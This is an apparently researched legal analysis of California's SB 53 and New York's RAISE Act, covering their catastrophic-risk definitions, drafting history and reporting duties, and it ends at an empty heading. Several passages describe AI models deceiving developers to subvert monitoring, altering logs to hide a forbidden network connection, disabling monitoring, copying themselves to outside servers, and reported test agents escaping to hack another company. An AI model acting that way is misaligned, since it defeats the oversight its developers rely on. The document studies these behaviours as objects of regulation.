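# The Three Catastrophic Risk Prongs in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

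## The two laws and the duties that depend on the term catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law (Cooley LLP, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

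In both laws a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things, the "prongs" of the definition:

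- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons prong);
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision (the autonomous-conduct prong);
- evading the control of its developer or user (the evasion prong).

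The prongs have the same wording in AGORA's archived copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Many harms fall outside the three prongs. The staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written while the bill was before the Assembly, lists deepfakes, propaganda, lost jobs and market concentration among the known risks of advanced models. None of these is a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense unless it leads to harm on the required scale through one of the prongs.

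### Which models and which companies

Both laws define a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad data set and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a **frontier model** if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run.

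The threshold measures computation, which is only a rough proxy for ability. A small model that was superb at designing pathogens would pose no "catastrophic risk" as the term is defined for the developers' duties, because that definition covers only frontier models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

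A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, and the civil penalties in both laws apply only to them. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue, for example, still has to report incidents but does not face those penalties if it fails to.

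By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", so the department has no regular duty to review the prongs.

### What a developer must do

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a **frontier AI framework**, which describes how it assesses, reduces and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects. Several are about organisation, such as internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The subject that matters most for the three prongs is the developer's thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic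 risk". A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability at which the framework calls for further assessment or safeguards. Each developer sets its own thresholds, but the prongs determine which abilities need one. For example, a framework must cover biological weapons but can omit propaganda.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. This omission was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain some means of checking the companies' claims. The hope is that the evidence will inform better laws later. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it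 makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The other duties draw on the same definition.

Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report can be part of a system card or model card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with each release.

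*Summaries of risk from internal use.* A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can use it. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. In California, they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting both these summaries and incident reports.

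*Incident reports.* Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", a term with its own four-part definition. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The definition of catastrophic risk limits this duty too. A company that lied about political bias in its model would not violate this ban, though it might violate another law.

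California also protects employees who work on these risks when they report, among other things, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue large developers for civil penalties. These go up to $1 million per violation in California, and New York allows more for repeat violations.

### Risks and incidents

A critical safety incident is any of the following, in identical words in the two laws' reporting rules:

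1. unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

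The laws treat catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents differently. A catastrophic risk is a possibility that the developer has to judge in advance, by asking what its model could do and how bad the result might be. The answer feeds into the developer's framework and published assessments. A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened, and discovering it starts the deadline for reporting it.

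Either can exist without the other. A model that could coach a competent chemist through the production of a nerve agent may pose a catastrophic risk from the day its training ends, and if nobody ever uses it that way there will never be an incident to report. In the other direction, suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them in a crime that injures one person. The developer has to report the theft even if nothing about it suggests a disaster with more than 50 victims, because the rules on stolen weights and on loss of control require only death or bodily injury. (The chapter of SB 53 that protects employees has a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights that leads only to property damage counts as well. The reporting duty uses the narrower one.)

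Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. It must meet certain conditions, and the last depends on the three prongs, because the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that lies to its developer about having run the unit tests would probably not qualify.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much the two terms can differ. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Snow was speaking about the event, and whether the same models posed a catastrophic risk was a separate question for OpenAI to assess.

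### No ban on dangerous models

Both laws require a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. They leave that decision to the developer, and neither prohibits the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. So would the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, since repealed, which FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes.

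The law also constrains releases indirectly, because a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing it anyway is a violation. But the developer can change the framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, described the obligation to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it. This slightly understates the law, which makes the plan compulsory and requires it to cover the ten subjects. Whether a developer has complied can depend a good deal on how clearly it wrote its framework. Johnston's group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and its position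 is that the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the developer pays a share of the regulator's costs. This rule can resemble a licence, but it does not involve any test of the model's risk.

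California may go further. In a November announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards set by the state and for a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, neither of which is in SB 53.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with engineers in San Francisco and New York had revenue of $2 billion in 2026. In February 2027 it sets out to improve a model on which it has already used 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. It plans another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The company is therefore training a frontier model from the day the new run starts, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It needs a published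 framework that covers the model and a disclosure statement on file in New York.

Halfway through the run, testers find that the model can solve problems in the production of a nerve agent about as well as a specialist, and that it writes unusually persuasive political advertisements. The nerve-agent ability falls under the weapons prong, so the company has to assess it against the thresholds in its framework and apply whatever safeguards it promised there. Neither law requires the company to assess the model's skill at political advertising, because no prong covers it.

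In May the company starts using the model on its own code, and in June it gives an outside laboratory access to the model for safety testing. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company therefore hasn't deployed the model and doesn't yet owe a transparency report. The definition of catastrophic risk still applies, because it covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. If the company assesses whether the model could evade its monitoring and run somewhere else, it must send a summary of that assessment to both states.

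Then, during ordinary coding work, the model alters an activity log, hiding a forbidden network connection from the company's monitors. This would not be reportable in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but here the company has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting deadlines are running. If the company decides it doesn't, no report is due, and the states may never learn of it.

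In September the company starts selling access to the model and publishes its transparency report the same day. The company has concluded in its assessment that a material risk of a mass poisoning remains even with the safeguards in place. If its framework permits release despite that risk, the release is lawful under both statutes. However, the company may not announce that the risk is negligible.

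In November a customer loses control of an agent built on the model, and the agent injures a warehouse worker. This is probably a critical safety incident because the loss of control caused bodily injury, and the company must report it even though only one person was hurt.

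## How the wording developed and where California and New York still differ

The three prongs developed from two earlier definitions. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, listed "critical harms". New York's legislators reused much of that list, partly word for word, in the text they passed in June 2025. By then, California's legislators were writing a new definition for SB 53, which they narrowed over the summer and enacted in September 2025. New York replaced its definition with California's in March 2026.

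The table compares the versions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 as enacted and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage or loss |
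| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Creation or use of one | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Conducting or assisting in any cyberattack | No separate mention | Any cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
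| Autonomy needed for other crimes | Limited human oversight, intervention or supervision | Limited human intervention | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Crimes | Any in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Any in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
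| Loss of control | Not in the definition | Evading the developer or user | A matter for testing, not in the definition | Evading the developer or user |

### SB 1047's critical harms

A critical harm under SB 1047 was one that a model had "caused or materially enabled" and that belonged to one of four classes. They appear in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024):

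1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model conducted the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
3. harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime for a human;
4. other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

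No later text has anything like the catch-all for "other grave harms". It might have covered a model that ran a city's water treatment so badly that thousands of people died, even though nobody had attacked the system or committed a crime. But SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with a catch-all in the definition, no developer could have written a complete list of what to test for. The bill also didn't define "mass casualties", so a developer could not have known whether an attack with 15 deaths would count, whereas the later texts all give a number.

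SB 1047 had no counterpart to the evasion prong. It dealt with loss of control in other provisions, which required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and to report certain incidents. Reportable incidents included the escape of a model's weights and a model doing things that no user had requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

In the passages of Newsom's veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider where people used them. The message did not object to the list of harms. He then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The report's examples of severe harm were "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", which correspond closely to the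 three prongs. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat these examples almost exactly.

### From the July draft to the final SB 53

The draft of 8 July 2025 defined catastrophic risk in two steps. It first defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to give expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; or evade the control of its developer or user. It then defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm "involving a dangerous capability".

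Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the choice of capabilities in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what older technology already allows. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, they wrote, but a frontier model can guide that person through making a new one. They argued that all four capabilities would once have required expert knowledge. This argument explains the inclusion of weapons and hacking well, but it explains evasion less well, because the danger of evasion comes from what the model itself does and has little to do with sharing expertise.

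On 16 July the committee published amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. They lowered the number of victims from more than 100 to more than 50 and added murder and assault by name. They would also have treated a model reaching one of the developer's capability thresholds for the first time as a critical safety incident. A company whose model became able to help with a nerve agent would have had to tell the attorney general, even if nobody had used the model that way. The enacted law has no such duty, so the state has to rely on the transparency report at release and the periodic summaries of risk from internal use.

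Legislators narrowed the bill again on 5 September with amendments that the committee's staff described as a response to "opposition concerns". The amendments merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, an incident must involve a model "doing" one of the listed things, whereas the draft required a capacity to do them. This changes little for a developer's testing, because the thresholds in the developer's framework still concern capabilities.

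The biggest change concerns cyberattacks. If a gang had a model write its malware and find weaknesses in a bank's network, while gang members chose the targets and approved each step, the July draft would have covered this because the model was assisting in a cyberattack. The autonomous-conduct prong in the final wording would not apply, because it requires the model itself to engage in the attack with no meaningful human oversight. In its September analysis, the committee still justified the category by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, even though the September amendments had removed that kind of help to a human attacker from the category.

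The autonomy threshold for ordinary crimes also became stricter, changing from "limited human intervention" to no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A model whose operator glances at its work once a day arguably acts with limited intervention, but it is harder to say whether that glance counts as meaningful oversight.

The draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law covers only a single incident. If a model stole $5 million from each of 300 companies over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion, the draft would have counted the thefts as one scheme. Under the enacted law, someone would have to argue that they were a single incident.

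The weapons and evasion wording came through the summer almost unchanged.

### New York's June 2025 text

New York's bill was introduced in March 2025 and passed both houses on 12 June. This version defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". The harm counted only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it, through either a CBRN weapon or autonomous criminal conduct. The full text is in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

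The June 2025 RAISE text referred to the "creation or use" of a weapon and did not require expert-level assistance. It could have applied if a model gave ordinary advice on when and where to attack to a group that already had a chemical weapon, provided the advice materially enabled the attack. The present weapons prong requires expert-level help with the weapon's creation or release.

*Crimes.* The June 2025 RAISE text covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding such a crime. Arson and kidnapping would have qualified, as well as murder and theft. The model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention". The first version of the bill, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, used "limited human intervention", so New York's legislators tightened this condition some months before California's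 did.

The June 2025 RAISE text set three further causation requirements for cases where a human being's act came between the developer's conduct and the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The harm also had to be one that a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

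This test could have removed much of what the weapons wording covered. If a customer used a model to make a pathogen and killed 200 people with it, the customer would be an intervening human actor, as would almost anyone who makes or uses such a weapon. The attorney general might easily show that the model was a substantial factor and that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. It would be much harder to show that mass murder was a *probable* consequence of releasing the model, because nearly all of a large model's users have no such intention. The developer would therefore have had a strong defence in the case that worried legislators most, although a court might have accepted that the killings were probable if the company's own tests had shown that the model was very good at this work and that its safeguards were easy to defeat.

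*Loss of control.* The June 2025 RAISE text required a developer to describe how it tested whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user "in a manner that would increase the risk of critical harm". Evasion was one item in a list that also included misuse, modification and combination with other software. It was not a separate route to a critical harm, so a disaster caused by an escaped model counted only if it came about through a weapon or a crime.

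In its comparison of the two bills, the California committee credits New York's with independent audits and whistleblower protections, but the version that passed has neither. The committee's footnote links to an earlier version.

### What New York gained and lost by switching

The new definition covers several disasters that the old one did not. A chemical attack with 60 deaths, carried out with a model's expert help, was below the old scale of 100 people and is above the new one. For a cyberattack, nobody now has to identify a crime in the penal law that matches what the model did. The special test for intervening humans has also gone, and the new text requires only that the developer's work "materially contribute" to the harm. (One related clause survived: a developer may still argue in court that someone or something else was responsible.)

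The evasion prong is the most important gain. Suppose a model copies itself onto outside computers and uses so much of their capacity that a payments network fails, at a cost of $2 billion. It may be impossible to show that the model had anything like criminal intent or recklessness, in which case the evasion prong would cover the incident but the old definition would not.

New York's law also lost some coverage. A model that controls warehouse machinery might, entirely on its own, start fires that destroy $1.5 billion of goods without hurting anyone. The June 2025 RAISE text covered this because it would be arson if a human did it. The fires would now count only if the model was evading control, since arson is not among the four crimes in the present law and lighting a fire with machinery the model is authorised to run is hardly a cyberattack. The new definition also requires a single incident,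 so it rules out adding together separate events, which the old one may have allowed.

The amendments also removed RAISE's separate threshold for models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Under the June 2025 text, a distilled copy of a frontier model was covered if the computing cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, it must exceed 10^26 operations like any other model, and a small, cheap copy may well fall below that.

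The larger cuts were to the duties attached to the definition. The June 2025 RAISE text prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "deploy" included ordinary use inside the company. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could demand to see the safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. Developers also had to report thefts of model weights and serious failures of their controls, even if nobody was hurt, when the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law has none of these provisions in that form.

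In exchange, New York gained California's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. These give the state more regular information but no power to stop a release. New York gave up much more than it gained on what a developer must do about a dangerous model, though the exchange was fairly even on the definition alone.

### Eight days in March 2026

Governor Hochul signed the June 2025 RAISE text on 19 December 2025, and it became chapter 699 of that year's laws, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The bill's sponsors celebrated "a new floor for AI safety" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). But Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to change the text. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls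 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The text Hochul first signed was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the amending bill, S 8828, passed the Assembly on 11 March and reached the governor on 20 March, a day after that effective date. She signed it on 27 March.

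The June 2025 RAISE text therefore appears to have been in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. The section of S 8828 that moved the effective date to 1 January 2027 took effect on signature, and nothing in the version published by the New York State Senate backdates it. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026), a copy of one section of the old law, is marked "Effective March 19, 2026", and the law firm Alston & Bird gave the same date.

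The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) is one piece of evidence on the other side. It omits the RAISE Act from its list of laws that took effect that month, although it lists chapters 675 and 707 of 2025 as taking effect on 19 March. Its compilers may have expected the amendment to arrive in time, but the omission did not change the Act's effective date.

For those eight days, New York apparently prohibited the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. California has had no such prohibition. To enforce New York's prohibition now, a prosecutor would have to show that liability for conduct during those eight days survived the later change of date. Neither version has been in force in New York since 27 March. The old article will be repealed and the new one will take effect on 1 January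 2027.

### Differences in the frameworks and in incident reporting

The two laws now define catastrophic risk in the same words, as the official code in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) confirms. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), wrongly says the evasion prong requires the evasion to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition belongs to the rule on reporting deception by a model. In the evasion prong it would make the definition circular, because whether there was a catastrophic risk would depend on whether catastrophic risk had increased.

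The states differ in how they use the definition, beginning with the frontier AI framework. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its capability thresholds and the other required subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company might describe its approach to biological weapons by writing that it tests models for dangerous knowledge and applies stronger safeguards above an internal threshold. A New York regulator could reasonably object that the company omitted which tests it runs, what result crosses the threshold and which safeguards follow.

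The drafting history suggests that the difference matters. The July draft of SB 53 required a description "in specific detail". California's legislators removed this phrase, and three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that they appreciated the change to the level of detail. New York's legislators then copied most of California's sentence and added "in detail".

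A company that publishes one framework for the whole country will need to meet New York's standard. This could strengthen California's law too, because SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding. A specific promise written for New York becomes one that California's attorney general can enforce. That risk of enforcement also gives the company a reason to promise as little as the words "in detail" allow.

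California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". New York requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time under New York's law by delaying its formal conclusion.

In a hypothetical case, a company's engineers find logs on 1 March showing that a model disabled its monitoring and hid the fact. On 10 March, an internal review concludes that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it reportable. New York's deadline would be 4 March if the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the review ended, making its report due on 25 March. The state might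 reply that discovery means finding the logs, which would make the deadline 16 March. California's statute has no definition of "discovering" that would settle this.

The trade associations considered even a 15-day deadline too rigid, because a company may not know all the facts by then. Both laws partly address this concern by letting a developer file an amended report later. New York kept the 72-hour deadline from its earlier law, which likewise started the clock once a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred.

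Summaries of risk from internal use are usually due every three months. In California, a developer can change to a different schedule by informing the state. In New York, it has to request the change and the regulator has to agree. This difference could matter particularly for the evasion prong, because a model can evade control before its release.

### New York's regulator and the review of the definition

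The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports and the summaries, and it can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". It can also consider new reporting and publication requirements, for example about what a developer has learned after an incident.

SB 53 gives no California regulator powers comparable to New York's. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. An early version would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

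This difference could matter for the prongs, because neither law defines "expert-level assistance", "meaningful human oversight" or "evading the control". New York's office could adopt a rule on how a framework should address these terms, such as what kinds of human review a developer should treat as meaningful. The office could not add a fourth prong or remove the requirement of large-scale harm, because it can only implement the statute, and only the legislature can rewrite it. Even a modest rule on one of these terms would probably influence developers everywhere, because the same words apply in California.

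From January 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the law, which could concern any part of it, including the definition of "catastrophic risk". California's yearly review does not cover that definition. If the prongs turn out to miss an important danger, an official proposal to change them is therefore more likely in New York.

The rest of each statute could also affect how courts read the shared definition. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's act has no such requirement, and its findings refer to catastrophic risks without giving examples. A California court therefore has more support for reading an unclear word broadly. The states' criminal codes also differ, which affects what counts as murder, assault, extortion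 or theft.

### Penalties and reach

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that failed to report three incidents could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York if each failure counted as a separate violation.

Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The June 2025 RAISE text had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and it let the attorney general seek a court order against a violation. The amended act provides only for penalties. California's legislators similarly cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million in an earlier version to $1 million.

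The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no such clause, so its reach depends on the general limits on a state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere. The difference hardly matters for a model sold across the United States, because its developer also deploys it in New York.

This difference matters for models that a company uses only internally. If a developer trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, SB 53 applies and the RAISE Act does not. The RAISE Act would also apply if a single team used the model in Manhattan. It might also apply if the model escaped and copied itself to a server in Buffalo, since the model would then arguably be "operating" in New York. The developer could therefore acquire duties in New York because of the event that the evasion prong describes.

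Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 has whistleblower provisions. They repeat the three prongs but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", which removes the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law therefore protects a safety researcher at a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York's RAISE Act has no general exception of this kind, but developers can redact their published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law.

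### Uniform wording or a broader New York definition

When Hochul signed the bill in December, she presented it as part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). That description fit the agreed amendment better than it fit the text she signed.

A common definition has practical advantages. A developer can assess a model once and use the results in every state. Officials in Sacramento and Albany can compare reports about the same kinds of danger, and a court in one state can draw on the other's decisions. There was also a political reason for a common definition. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump had issued an executive order to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and laws that share a definition are harder to criticise as a patchwork. Wiley's lawyers still called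 New York's law "another unique state standard" because of differences such as the 72-hour deadline.

The argument for the original wording is that a short list of crimes omits some serious ones. A model that can act on its own for days could do great damage by arson, kidnapping or poisoning a reservoir. Some of these acts would count as murder or assault if enough people were hurt, but a disaster that only destroys property may not. A general reference to serious crimes covers acts that nobody thought to list. But it is also less precise, and Hochul's complaint about specificity has some force because a developer would have to consider a large part of the penal law.

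That burden seems smaller in practice than in theory. Developers need to know whether a model can pursue a harmful plan for a long time without help and whether anyone would notice. The answer is useful for nearly every crime, so they do not need separate tests for arson and theft. New York could have adopted California's evasion prong and lower victim threshold while keeping its own broader list of crimes. The law would then still have covered the warehouse fires, and developers would have had little extra testing to do.

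If New York had changed California's list of four crimes, the two states would have had different definitions of catastrophic risk, which might have given a third state a reason to write its own. That was a serious objection for a legislature that wanted other states to follow. But the need for consistency does not show that these four crimes are the right ones, and both states now depend on the same list.

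## Scale, causation and exclusions that apply to every prong

A model that does one of the things in the three prongs creates a catastrophic risk only if several other conditions are also true. Both laws pack these conditions into one long sentence and a short list of exclusions. Taken apart, the definition requires all of the following:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer would materially contribute to the harm.
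3. The harm meets the scale condition: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. The incident involves a frontier model doing at least one of the things in the prongs.
6. The risk does not come from one of three excluded sources.

The definition offers a choice in only two places, between people and property in the scale condition and among the three prongs.

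### Summaries that turn the conditions into alternatives

Some published summaries wrongly present the casualty and damage thresholds as an alternative to the three prongs, when they apply to every prong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four items joined by "or", with the casualty and damage figures first and the three prongs after them. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab gives the same kind of list. Both also write "50 or more" people, although the law's threshold is more than 50.

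If the four items were alternatives, a model that stole $300 from one bank account without human supervision would pose a catastrophic risk. So would a model that killed 60 patients by giving a chain of clinics bad advice about doses. Under the actual definition, the theft is far too small and the bad advice doesn't fit any prong.

The summary by MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives only the scale figures. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) introduces the prongs with "This includes scenarios such as", which makes them sound like examples, although the statute's list is complete. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* are both short and accurate, treating the prongs as the ways in which large-scale harm must come about.

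The mistake could lead an employee who relied on the four-item list to report a danger to the attorney general as a catastrophic risk, and learn only afterwards that SB 53's protection for such reports did not apply.

### How likely the harm has to be

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material" or attaches a probability to either word. But both words are common in other areas of law, and their use there gives some idea of how a court might read them.

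California's courts have long treated unlikely events as foreseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a telephone booth with a man inside who could not get the door open. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find this foreseeable. The question was whether a reasonably thoughtful person would take that general kind of accident into account, regardless of exactly how it happened. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not need to predict which group will attack which city for the risk to be foreseeable. The standard is also objective, so a company that avoided testing its model probably could not call a danger unforeseeable if a careful company would have found it.

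The closest comparison for "material" is securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that denied it was holding merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible future event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under this test, a small chance of a very large disaster can be material. If a developer estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that its model will lead to an attack that kills 2,000 people, the expected toll is four deaths a year, and the risk would be hard to call immaterial. A one-in-a-billion chance of the same attack would be much easier to call immaterial. Neither law sets a threshold between the two.

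A court could in theory read "material" as "more likely than not", but the laws would then have almost no effect. No company would knowingly release a model with a better-than-even chance of causing mass deaths, so the frameworks would have no risks to manage. New York's legislators also knew how to require a higher probability, since their June 2025 text used the phrase "probable consequence" for harm inflicted by another person, and the current text omits that phrase.

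This vagueness may discourage employees from reporting dangers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls catastrophic risk a "difficult-to-calculate bar" and warns that employees may keep quiet because they cannot work out whether a danger meets it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether the definition covers human error or a vulnerability in a model's design. It probably does, because it depends on what the model might do and how much harm might follow, whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. But Luskin is right that companies will argue about these questions in court.

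Judging whether a risk is material is easier for developers than for employees, because developers choose their own capability thresholds and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Two companies with the same test results could therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions.

### What counts as a material contribution

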